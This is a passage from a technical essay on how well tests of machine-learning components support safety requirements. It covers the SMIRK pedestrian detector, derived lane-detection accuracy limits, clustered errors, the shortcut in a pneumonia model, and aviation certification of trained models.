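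SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it braked at the first frame in which the radar estimated a time to collision of less than four seconds.

### How good each link is

The speed requirement has the strongest link to its test. It limits the time taken to process an image in the simulator, and the developers measured that time there. The slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds, about half of the 100 milliseconds allowed. An assessor might ask which computer the developers used, but would have little other reason to doubt that the result shows the requirement is met. The link for position error is nearly as strong. The worst error was about a quarter of the limit, although the developers could measure position error only for pedestrians the detector had found.

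The link for the 93% requirement is weaker because of how the developers calculated the result. They got 94.4% by dividing the number of correctly identified pedestrians by the number of all images within 80 metres, including those with no pedestrian. A perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%, and would have failed if more than 7% of the images had been empty. For the child, the developers divided by images of the child only and got 99.4%. Calculated the same way, the figure for all pedestrians is 98.0%.

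All of these images also come from a stationary car, whereas the performance requirements cover pedestrians the car would hit within four seconds, according to its radar. The test therefore uses a different mix of images from the one the requirements describe.

A bigger problem is that SMIRK exceeds the 7% limit on missed pedestrians for the construction worker when its safety cage is on. The overall miss rate within 50 metres is 3.2%, but switching on the cage adds 2,762 misses, all within that range, and 2,546 of them are images of the worker. The three verification figures followed the same routes, so each accounts for about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. SMIRK with its cage therefore misses the worker in about 9% of that figure's images.

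Borg and colleagues report the numbers behind this calculation but single out children as the "most troublesome slice". The cage was designed to reject whatever looks unfamiliar, and it probably rejected the construction worker because it had learned what is normal from three people in casual or business clothes. In the running system, one such rejection could be enough to prevent braking, because SMIRK keeps rejecting any object that the cage has rejected once. SMIRK did brake in all four system test scenarios with the worker, which is some reassurance. Still, the fourth robustness requirement is that the model identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and people who work on roads are an important case.

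The test for false positives is stricter than the hazard requires in one way. About half of the detector's 330 false positives within 80 metres were images of the child in which it had drawn a badly fitting box, so braking would have been the right response. The test is too easy in another way, because its only objects are cubes and pyramids, while the developers' own examples of things that might cause false braking are an animal and a traffic cone. They acknowledge that their negative examples are very limited, since the simulator contains only what somebody puts in it. They also had to switch off the cage's check for unfamiliar images within 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person.

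The link between requirement and test is weakest for the first robustness requirement, that the model perform as required in all situations within the domain. The tests cover a grid of routes, so to conclude that the requirement is met, an assessor has to assume that the model behaves similarly between the grid points. The pedestrians in the verification data also followed the same 616 routes as those in the development data, so only the people were new. Paterson and colleagues recommend collecting verification data with an adversarial mindset and including more of the realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble.

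Having 200,000 images adds little evidence that SMIRK recognises people of any appearance. The sample-size formula assumes independent trials, but the images show only three figures, so for this question they are closer to three trials.

Finally, the system tests support the top-level requirement, but SMIRK only has to start braking to pass them. Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios ended in a collision, and both counted as passes. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car was still travelling at 15.99 metres per second when it hit her. This was the only scenario in which anyone moved straight towards the car. The collision may have been unavoidable, but the stated purpose of braking in such cases is to make the impact less severe, and here braking barely slowed the car.

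The published evidence does not justify AI Sweden's description of SMIRK's safety case as "proof that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals". But outsiders can find these problems only because the developers published so much.

### Kinds of trace link

SMIRK's records contain several kinds of trace link, and each needs a different justification:

- A **refinement link** connects a requirement to the smaller ones derived from it, such as the braking requirement to its two halves. It needs a side claim that the smaller ones are sufficient.
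- A **satisfaction link** connects a requirement to whatever is supposed to fulfil it. In ordinary software this is a piece of code. In SMIRK it is often a data requirement, and a mark in the matrix means only that the data requirement addresses the other "at least partly".
- A **verification link** connects a requirement to a test case. It needs an argument that the test measures the right property on the right inputs.
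- An **evidence link** connects a test report to a claim in the safety case, which requires the report to be trustworthy.
- A **version link** connects a model to the data, code and settings that produced it, and a test result to the model it came from.

A tool can easily check that a link exists, but checking that it is correct usually means reading the items at both ends. For example, SMIRK's test plan links the test on partly visible pedestrians to a data requirement about viewing angles, but the requirement about partial views is two places further down the list.

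SMIRK's test plan divides the verification data into slices, such as running pedestrians or children, and has a note beside most of them naming the requirement they check. Only one of the four robustness requirements, the one on pose, appears in these notes. For the other three, the plan includes only a general statement that model testing covers them, so an assessor has to work out which results apply.

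The opposite case, a test without a requirement, can be just as informative. SMIRK did worst on pedestrians partly outside the picture, whom the model with its cage found in only 78% of images. No requirement sets a limit for this group, so the result could not count as a failure. The developers entered it in a log of erroneous behaviour, as AMLAS prescribes. The low detection rate may not matter much, because somebody walking into view is soon fully visible. But it should prompt the team to ask whether a requirement is missing, as the orphaned workshop routine did in the solar array example.

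A related gap is that the matrix links the limit on missed pedestrians to only one data requirement, that the data include every type of pedestrian. On its own, the detector missed 165 images of pedestrians within 50 metres. It also missed 165 images of partly visible pedestrians, very probably the same ones. If so, the requirement on partial views is the data requirement most relevant to the detector's close-range misses, but the matrix does not link it to the limit.

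### Links that go stale

A trace link that is correct when recorded can be wrong a month later. In conventional software, engineers can follow the links from a change to the few tests they need to repeat.

Retraining a model is different because it can change every number inside the model. No part of SMIRK's detector corresponds to "children" or "within 50 metres", so the team cannot argue that retraining left those results unaffected. If the developers retrain SMIRK to fix the problem with the construction worker, they have to repeat every test of what the model recognises. The speed result would probably still hold, since a network of the same size should take about as long to run, but that test is easy to repeat anyway.

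They would also have to revisit the settings around the model. The detector reports a pedestrian only if its confidence exceeds 0.448, a threshold the developers chose to keep false positives at 0.1% on part of the development data. Even for the model it was chosen for, this threshold gave higher false positive rates of 0.42% on the internal test data and 0.21% on the verification data. The cage has a separate threshold that depends on the cage's training.

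If the team trains on the construction worker, it can no longer use that figure as an independent test. The matrix would still link the appearance requirement to the verification data, but the link would be weaker evidence that the requirement is met. The team would need a new figure, preferably one in equally unfamiliar clothes.

Teams can automate part of this work by storing the versions of the model, data, thresholds and simulator with every test result, then using a script to flag each result whose versions are out of date. SMIRK's evidence suits this approach because outsiders can trace it to individual saved versions in a public repository.

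A version check does not detect changes in the conditions of use, though. If somebody used the unchanged SMIRK on roads with several pedestrians, as in the MoreSMIRK scenarios, every version number would still match, but the tests would no longer represent the conditions of use, so the fifth premise would be false.

Paterson and colleagues apply their deployment stage to every update as well as to the first release. In their stop-sign example, the model has to run on a small computer in the car, using a lighter software library that stores the model's numbers less precisely. The model may perform worse as a result, even though it hasn't been retrained, so the developers repeat the verification on the car's hardware. One open question the paper lists is how to keep verification evidence valid throughout a system's life.

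### Tracing in practice

SMIRK's developers were researchers who wanted outsiders to examine their records. Evidence from ordinary projects is less encouraging. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2013), Mäder, Jones and colleagues examined the tracing information in ten submissions to the FDA. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to evaluate the products' safety promptly, even though manufacturers had prepared the documents specifically for them. Ten submissions are too few to estimate how common each problem is.

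Rempel and Mäder (2017), in *Preventing Defects*, asked whether more complete tracing is associated with better software. They measured how completely the existing trace links in 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects supported each of four development activities. Using a regression model, they found that more complete links were associated with lower defect rates for three of the four activities.

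This is decent evidence that tracing is useful, but it doesn't show that the links caused the improvement. Careful teams may both keep better records and write better code. Also, the study measured whether links were present, but most of SMIRK's problems are in links that are present.

Keeping links complete is tedious, and researchers have started using language models to do it. In *LiSSA* (2025), Fuchß, Hey and colleagues used search to find candidate pairs of items, then had a language model decide whether each pair should be linked. This clearly outperformed earlier methods at linking requirements and documentation to code, but they judged that it needed further improvement before practical use. Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a similar tool for car makers, TVR, which checks existing links between what stakeholders asked for and the system requirements, and suggests missing ones.

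A tool that compares texts could probably have caught SMIRK's mislabelled link between partial views and viewing angles. To find that no figure stands still, or that the cage rejects the construction worker, somebody has to read the scenario scripts and redo the arithmetic. An AI agent with access to the files could do that too, and could repeat it after each retraining.

Language models can also write test cases. For SMIRK's appearance requirement, a model could propose hundreds of figures in different clothes, and the expected result would be easy to decide because SMIRK should brake for all of them. For other requirements the expected result is harder to determine. If the language model works it out from the existing code, its tests will tend to confirm whatever the code already does, a weakness Hayhurst and colleagues found in tests that people write that way.

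Suggested links carry a similar risk. If a team accepts them without reading them, the matrix will contain more links, but the team will have no more evidence that the requirements are met.

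## When a passed test answers a different question from the requirement

A reviewer can read both a requirement and the test linked to it, approve the link, and still miss that the test checks something else. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a similar mismatch. The system is required to identify pedestrians pushing bicycles because they have caused failures in the past. The evidence linked to this requirement is an analysis that found such pedestrians are not under-represented in the training data. This is good evidence about the training data, but only a test of the model can show whether it has learned to identify these pedestrians.

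Picardi and colleagues include a later testing stage in their process, and they want evidence that the model meets its safety requirements, not just that it performs well. Still, a traceability matrix would have a filled cell in the requirement's row even if nobody ran the later test.

Premise 2 of the inference, that the test case checks the property the requirement names, can easily be false when a safety requirement is turned into a test of a model. Safety engineers write about collisions and cars leaving their lanes, while the people who train models measure the share of images a model gets right.

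### From 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour to an accuracy of 0.889

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, follow one such translation from top to bottom. They derive requirements and report no tests. Their example is a car that steers itself along the centre of its lane on a US highway. A trained model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The requirements become narrower in four steps:

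1. **The car** must stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, a rate far too low for test driving to confirm.
2. **The perception system** may misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row. The allowed probability of breaking this limit is 4.7 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour.
3. **The lane detector** must have a probability below 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of failing throughout 143 frames, which gives an error limit of 0.027 per frame.
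4. **The trained model** must have an accuracy of at least 0.889.

The figures in step 2 correspond to physical distances and times, while step 4 contains neither. A centred car has 0.95 m between its side and each marking, so an error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m. The camera apparently takes 100 frames a second, because a limit of 0.94 seconds elsewhere in the derivation becomes 94 frames. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

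The conversion happens in step 3. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that one error makes the next more likely, and they use a growth factor of 1.05 per frame. They leave the full derivation to a later paper, so the formula here is a reconstruction, but it reproduces their figure. If the error probability starts at *P* and grows by 5% with each frame, the probability of 143 errors in a row is

*P* × 1.05*P* × 1.05<sup>2</sup>*P* × … × 1.05<sup>142</sup>*P* = *P*<sup>143</sup> × 1.05<sup>10153</sup>

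The exponent 10,153 is the sum of the whole numbers from 0 to 142. Setting the result equal to 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> gives *P* = 0.027.

If this is the formula they used, it is flawed, because the probability for a single frame exceeds 1 from the 76th frame onwards and is above 27 by the last. Capping the probability at 1 would raise the limit from 0.027 to about 0.24, so this flaw makes the requirement stricter. Another problem makes it looser, because the limit of 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> applies to one stretch of 143 frames, whereas the requirement above it applies to an hour, which contains 360,000 frames at which such a stretch could begin.

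The paper also sets a limit of 0.798 on how often the detector may report no marking at all. This limit fits a simpler reconstruction with no growth factor, *P*<sup>94</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The derivation therefore seems to treat errors as related in one place and independent in another.

The largest jump is in the last step. An error limit of 0.027 implies an accuracy of 0.973, but Shahbeigi and colleagues choose 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. They justify this by citing other safeguards in the system and validation results, but specify neither. Putting the resulting error rate of 0.111 into the reconstructed formula gives a value above 10<sup>78</sup>, which cannot be a probability.

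They then return to 0.027 to set limits on recall (the share of real markings that the model finds) and precision (the share of reported markings that are real). Recall must exceed 0.910 and precision 0.995. But if every frame contains a marking, as most frames on a highway would, a model at exactly those limits is wrong in 9.4% of frames. It would pass the accuracy requirement even though its error rate is more than three times the 0.027 limit.

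### Errors that come in runs

The detector's allowable error rate depends almost entirely on whether its errors cluster. The table gives the highest error rate per frame that keeps the probability of 143 consecutive errors at 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, recalculated under each of four assumptions.

| Assumption about errors | Highest error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Each frame is independent | 0.86 |
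| The probability grows 5% per frame, up to 1 | 0.24 |
| The probability grows 5% per frame without a cap | 0.027 |
| All 143 frames fail together | 0.0000000006 |

A detector could be wrong on 86% of frames and still meet the requirement if its errors were independent from frame to frame, but on only about one in 1.7 billion if its errors occur together. An accuracy test counts errors without regard to their order, so it can't show which case applies.

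Suppose a model has an accuracy of exactly 0.889. If its errors are independent, the probability of failing on 143 frames in a row is 0.111<sup>143</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−137</sup>. If the model instead fails on every frame of one road in nine, perhaps because the markings there are worn, the probability is 0.111. In both cases, the test report would show the same accuracy, and the paper's trace table, which links every requirement to the one above it, would be complete.

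Real detectors are closer to the second kind than independence would suggest. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that missed a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or roughly 160 frames of recorded driving. A detector that missed half of all frames at random would miss 160 in a row about once in 10<sup>48</sup> attempts. This is a single case, chosen as an illustration, but it is enough to rule out independence for that detector.

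Runs of errors matter because the rest of the system can usually compensate for a few scattered ones. In a scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker keeps track of a stopped car through eight consecutive missed detections and loses it at the ninth. Five more misses lead to a crash. With a detector that misses every tenth frame, the tracker would never lose the car. A detector that misses 14 frames in a row and then detects the car in the next 126 has the same miss rate, but it leads to a crash.

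The same difficulty arises in aviation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The system examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the model finds it in at least six. It must not fail to confirm a sign in more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. Pai treats the images as independent and derives a limit of 0.1 misses per image.

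At that miss rate, the system would fail 0.5 times in 10,000 if errors were independent, which is well within the limit. If a dirty sign causes the model to fail in all 12 images, the failure rate is 1,000 in 10,000, or 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that images from one approach are not independent, and concludes that the calculation can be used to set the requirements but not to verify them. Developers must instead test with realistic image sequences against all the requirements, including the limit per taxi operation.

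This is the right remedy because, if each trial is a whole approach to a sign, the result reflects runs of errors without anybody having to model them. But by the usual formula, showing a rate below 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. SMIRK's limit on five-image sequences with two or more misses was a modest step toward this kind of test.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

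Accuracy also counts every error equally. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that a phantom lane marking inside the real one is more dangerous than one beyond it, because it can make the car move sideways, but their accuracy requirement counts both errors the same.

In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) checked whether more accurate lane detectors keep a car closer to the lane centre. They connected four detectors to the steering controller of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and simulated 100 one-second drives based on real recordings. They then repeated the drives with a road patch designed to mislead the detector. The deviation in the table is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, averaged over the drives.

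| Detector | Accuracy | Deviation | Accuracy with patch | Deviation with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.21 m | 0.68 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.18 m | 0.60 | 0.58 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.21 m | 0.51 | 0.72 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.20 m | 0.59 | 0.38 m |

On normal roads, the lane detector PolyLaneNet was 15 percentage points less accurate than SCNN but kept the car just as well centred. With the patch, it kept the car closest to the centre, although two other detectors were more accurate. Sato and Chen explain that the accuracy measure counts a point as wrong if it is more than 20 pixels off, even when the detected lines run parallel to the real ones and the car can still steer by them. The measure also gives distant points as much weight as near ones.

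The comparison is limited because all four detectors did well on normal roads, which left little difference for any measure to predict, and because one second is shorter than the 1.43 seconds that matter in the lane-centering requirement. Accuracy here is also a share of points along a marking, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.889 threshold. But they show that a lane detector's accuracy can be a poor predictor of where the car goes.

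Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, constructed cases in which a lane detector's precision and recall overstate or understate its safety. In one, a car travels at 100 km/h and detects the left marking only up to 30 metres ahead. Precision is about 100% and recall about 75%, but if the lane ended there, the car would still be doing 65 km/h after braking over those 30 metres. In another, the detector misplaces both markings symmetrically. Precision and recall are near zero, but the midpoint between the markings is almost right, so the car would stay in its lane.

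Object detection has the same problem. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) examines a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and reports nothing that isn't there, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car might hit, so the paper's safety score for the scene is zero. Recall would have been the same if the detector had found the cyclist and missed a parked car instead.

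Researchers have therefore proposed measures that give dangerous errors more weight. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly several measures correlate with the collision rate of a simulated car. The correlation was 0.70 for the standard measure, mean average precision, and 0.93 for the team's own measure, which penalises a detector for placing an object farther away than it is or for failing to cover its near side. The team that designed the measure also ran the comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful.

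These measures are still substitutes for the property in the requirement. Their scores depend on judgments such as how much worse it is to hit a cyclist than a car. Kaul and colleagues, who rate errors by how hard a car would have to brake or swerve, found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. They recommend using the ratings to find failures worth investigating, but caution that the ratings do not replace tests in which the whole system drives.

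### Averages over unequal conditions

Suppose it rains during 10% of driving, and a lane detector is wrong in every rainy frame and in 1% of the others. Its accuracy is 0.891, so it meets the 0.889 requirement even though it is useless in the rain. SMIRK had a milder version of this problem. It had a high miss rate for the construction worker, but its average miss rate was still acceptable.

Shahbeigi and colleagues address this by dividing the operational design domain into smaller sets of conditions, such as sun and rain, and attaching the performance requirements to each. The rain-blind detector would then fail the requirements for rain. This works only for conditions the team thinks to separate, and the team has to leave some out to keep the number of combinations manageable. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest ambient temperature as one that may not matter. But if the camera lens fogs up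 on cold mornings, temperature does matter, and the failures will be averaged into the results for all temperatures.

An average can also hide bad moments within a single drive. On one ten-second simulated motorway drive, a lane detector that Gamerdinger and colleagues tested had a mean safety score of 0.87 out of 1, which they class as very good, but its lowest score was 0.

The fourth model requirement in the lane-centering case study uses an average of this kind. The perception requirement caps lasting errors at 0.66 m, and the model requirement is that the mean squared error of the detected markings be less than "0.66 m". A squared error is measured in square metres, so the two limits are different even though the numbers match. A detector that places both markings 0.8 m too far left in every frame has a mean squared error of 0.64 m² and passes. The car's estimated position is then wrong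 by 0.8 m for the whole journey, which violates the perception requirement.

### Passing for the wrong reason

A test can measure the right property on suitable cases and still mislead if the model relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer in the test data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues documented this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a model on X-rays from two US hospital systems, one where 34% of the images showed pneumonia and one where about 1% did.

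On new images from the same two sources, the model ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. At a third hospital system, the figure was 82%. The researchers found that a model could identify which of the first two sources an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Ranking patients only by where their X-ray was taken would have scored 86%.

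An experiment supported the suspicion that the model used this shortcut. When the researchers balanced the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both sources, the model did about as well at the third hospital as on the internal test. When they made pneumonia ten times more common at one source, the model's results on the internal test improved, but its results at the third hospital did not. A developer who looked only at the internal test would have chosen the worse design.

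In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki adapt ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, to trained models. To guard against this problem, they add a requirement that developers analyse why each test passed or failed. The rule covers failures because they can mislead too, as they did when SMIRK drew its boxes around the child badly.

The rule is hard to follow because, as Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge, it requires interpreting the model to some degree, and neural networks are difficult to interpret. Testing on data from elsewhere, as Zech and colleagues did, is often more practical. It can expose a shortcut without anyone finding it inside the model, as long as the shortcut doesn't also work in the new place.

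### Writing down why a link holds

Safety engineers can reasonably reply that a trace link alone was never supposed to be enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, hold that developers must also justify why the lower-level requirements are adequate. Picardi and colleagues ask for a separate argument for confidence in each main item of a safety case, including the requirements, the data and the test results. If every link comes with a written reason, a reviewer can find the weak links.

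The lane-centering case study is good evidence for this view. Its trace table has a column of references to the reasoning behind each link, so a reader can check the arithmetic and find that 0.027 became 0.111. Without that reasoning, the reader would see only 0.889 a few columns to the right of 10<sup>−8</sup>.

Reviewers don't catch everything, however. A formal inspection of SMIRK found missing requirements, but SMIRK's published results still include a pass judged against the wrong limit. A reason can also be too vague to check. "Other safeguards" may well justify an accuracy of 0.889, but a reviewer would need to know which safeguards, and how many of the detector's errors they catch.

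Some gaps between a test and its requirement can't be found by reading the test's documentation. A reviewer of the pneumonia model could have read that the test images were new, numerous and from the same hospitals as the training images, and found nothing wrong. The model had to be tested on X-rays from a third hospital to expose the shortcut.

A written reason therefore helps most when it includes a testable assumption. For the lane detector, the assumption would be about how long its runs of errors last. The developers could check it by finding the longest runs in the recordings they already use to measure accuracy, if they have kept the frames in order.

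## Why tests of a trained model prove less than tests of written code

The pneumonia model's good test results did not carry over to a third hospital system. When engineers infer from a passed test that a requirement is met, they assume that the tested cases represent all the cases the requirement covers, so the results will carry over (premise 4). They can't test every case, so they need another reason to believe this premise. With written code, they can often find one by reading the program.

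### Reading between the tests

Suppose a car must brake whenever an obstacle is less than 40 metres ahead, and a programmer implements this requirement with a single comparison. A tester tries 5, 39 and 41 metres, but not 22.6. An engineer who follows the trace link from the requirement to that line of code can still see that the program handles 22.6 metres exactly as it handles 39, so the test at 39 metres is evidence about every distance below 40.

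SMIRK's pedestrian detector is a neural network, and no line of code in it sets how it treats pedestrians at different distances. If it detects a woman at 20 metres, an engineer cannot inspect the network to confirm that it would also detect her at 22.6 metres. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, explains in the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a network's layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices traceable to specific requirements, and neither do the individual lines of code that run it. Cofer concludes that the tracing objectives in existing aviation standards are irrelevant to such models.

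Bloomfield and colleagues noted in 2021 that a requirement may be traceable only to a whole network. In later work, they list insufficient test coverage among the typical reasons to doubt a safety case, and mention reasoning from the specific to the general as a known fallacy. An assessor can question the test coverage without having found a specific failure, such as one at 22.6 metres.

Their firm, the British consultancy Adelard, developed the argument further in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The report identifies two things that assurance loses when a system is trained rather than written as code. The first is the specification. Conventional assurance assumes that somebody has described the right behaviour for every input, but developers tend to use trained models for tasks where nobody can.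 If developers could describe it, they could probably write the program without AI. They instead give a general requirement, such as "identify humans within an image", and the training data serve as the detailed specification.

Testers also cannot infer a trained model's behaviour from its design. A model's output often changes irregularly as its input changes, so a tester cannot safely assume what happens between two test cases. Adelard argues that, without some way to extrapolate, testers would have to try every possible input to show that they had accounted for all defective behaviour. Even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

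British nuclear regulation calls for two kinds of support for computer-based systems, and both are weaker for a trained model. The first is evidence that the developers worked well at every stage. Good practice helps in conventional software because each stage catches faults from earlier stages, which is hard to do when nobody can recognise a fault inside the model. The second is an independent assessment of the finished system. Assessors can still analyse the code that runs the model, for example to prove that it will not crash, but for the model's own behaviour they often have only black-box tests, which show them just the inputs and outputs.

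A trained model's test results can carry over badly even to very similar inputs. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) trained a model to mark the railway track in pictures taken from trains, and scored it by how well its marked area overlapped the true one. The score was about 58% on the original test images, but fell below 5% when they added random noise to the images, even though the tracks were in the same places. Nothing in the original result indicated that the score would drop.

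### Where the argument stops

Adelard's conclusion applies to the claim that a model has no dangerous defects. A claim about how often a model fails is easier to support, because a random sample can represent a population even if nobody understands the model. The IDx-DR trial is good evidence that the software detects more than 75% of cases, although nobody traced that requirement to particular weights in the model. The number of samples needed to test a requirement depends on the failure rate it allows. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) write in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* that this number makes requirement-based testing impossible, which is right for the lane-keeping car's limit of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour but too strong as a general claim.

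The difference from written code is also a matter of degree. Large programs can be too complex for anyone to follow, and some networks are small enough to test almost exhaustively. Cofer distinguishes networks that process images from those that take a few sensor readings, each with a known minimum and maximum. Testing every combination of 100 values for each of three such inputs takes a million test cases, which a computer can run quickly. The values in between remain untested, but the gaps are small, and engineers can sometimes cover them with a formal proof.

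Collins Aerospace chose a network of this modest kind for an early project with the FAA. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces a slower conventional algorithm, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. It also avoids Adelard's first problem, because the older algorithm can supply an expected answer for any input the testers choose. The FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, but only at the low-criticality Level D.

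### Full coverage from a single test

Engineers usually guard against missing tests or requirements with structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code the tests exercised. This works in conventional software because different inputs take different paths through the code. If no test reaches a routine, as with the forgotten workshop routine in the solar array software, someone has to explain why the routine exists.

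A typical neural network has few separate paths. The program runs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image, and only the numbers differ. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage. A photograph of a blank wall would be enough, even for a model trained without images of children or snow-covered roads. This is why Cofer objects that coverage cannot reveal missing requirements, insufficient data or unintended behaviour.

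Researchers have tried to make the measure harder to satisfy. One approach treats each neuron as either on or off and records which patterns the tests have produced. Just 40 neurons have 2<sup>40</sup> possible patterns, about a trillion, so testers usually check smaller combinations instead, such as all four states of every pair of neurons. Sahu and Carlan applied a measure of this kind to a model that recognises stop signs. The model missed 3.3% of signs in the original test images, but 98.3% in images they had altered to produce patterns the original tests had not.

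The measure's apparent success here is hard to interpret. An image altered to produce a rare pattern of neuron activity may not resemble anything a car would ever encounter, and Sahu and Carlan caution that developers should check whether such artificial inputs could occur in real use. An untested line of code needs no such check, because engineers can compare the line with the requirements to decide whether it belongs in the program. They can't do this for a pattern of neuron activity, because it has no meaning that they could compare with a requirement.

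### Requirements on the data and the learning

Developers cannot trace a requirement into the model, so they trace it to what was used to train the model. SMIRK's matrix linked its model requirements to requirements on the data, and aviation regulators are adding a similar approach to their rules.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. As Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the definition, it consists of planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise, and be robust. Developers must justify their data, record how they produced each version of the model, test it on independent data, and show that it behaves the same once moved to the aircraft's computer.

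Some of this work addresses premise 4 directly. In Cofer's outline of the process, engineers examine three kinds of untested input:

- **Generalisation** concerns inputs that lie between the training examples but within the operational design domain.
- **Stability** concerns small disturbances around the training examples, like the noise in the railway images.
- **Robustness** concerns inputs near the edge of the domain.

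EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs. Developers usually combine tests on varied data with mathematical analysis to support such a limit. But a limit on average performance does not rule out failure on a particular input. It also generally depends on the new inputs resembling the old ones statistically, and the pneumonia model's inputs from the third hospital did not resemble its earlier ones.

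Learning assurance therefore gives an assessor several partial reasons to extend a test result to untested inputs, whereas written code can give one strong reason. EASA's restrictions are consistent with this. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially accept only models that learned from labelled data before entering service, and none at the two highest assurance levels, A and B.

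An international committee is preparing the standard that would turn these ideas into a common procedure. The European body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and the American body SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a public consultation on a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but they missed that date. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for supporting material.

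The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA has a more basic reservation, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as a concern that the standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to state and demonstrate properties of the deployed model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data behind it. The objection is reasonable. Careful work makes a good model more likely, but a record of a particular step is weak evidence about any one requirement if an assessor cannot trace how that step affected the model's behaviour.

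European rules are also unfinished. EASA's first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI is dated 10 November 2025, according to its paper for Asia-Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March, and EASA had still not responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. Separately, EASA took comments until 12 August on new guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026).

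### The runway sign classifier

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), which predates these proposals, gives a practical example of tracing to data. The researchers built a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. It could warn the crew, or brake automatically, if the aircraft was about to pass a holding sign without permission. They assigned the system to Level C and tried to meet the objectives of DO-178C.

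The developers gave the standard's terms new meanings, treating the data sets as the high-level requirements and the trained network as the low-level requirements. The requirements for the data said that the images had to include three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for the camera's distance from the sign, its height and its sideways offset. The developers tagged each image with its conditions, and a tool they wrote collected the tags into a traceability matrix. The published matrix contains these figures.

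| Condition | Images linked | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | fair 228, rain 108, fog 96, snow 48 | 480 |
| Time of day | dawn 180, morning 156, dusk 144, afternoon 72 | 552 |
| Airport | Boston 218, San Diego 48, San Francisco not listed | 266 |
| Distance | one row for all distances | 552 |
| Height | one row for all heights | 552 |

The matrix is useful because it shows that snow and San Diego are thinly covered. The times of day add up to 552 images but the kinds of weather add up to only 480, so at least 72 images have no weather tag, a gap the paper does not discuss. Every image also has the same general distance tag, so the matrix does not show whether the set includes any images of signs 14 to 16 metres away, which the data requirements call for.

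Even a perfect traceability matrix would show only that the images exist. Dmitriev and colleagues report an average precision of 100% for one of their networks on its test images, but give no separate result for snow.

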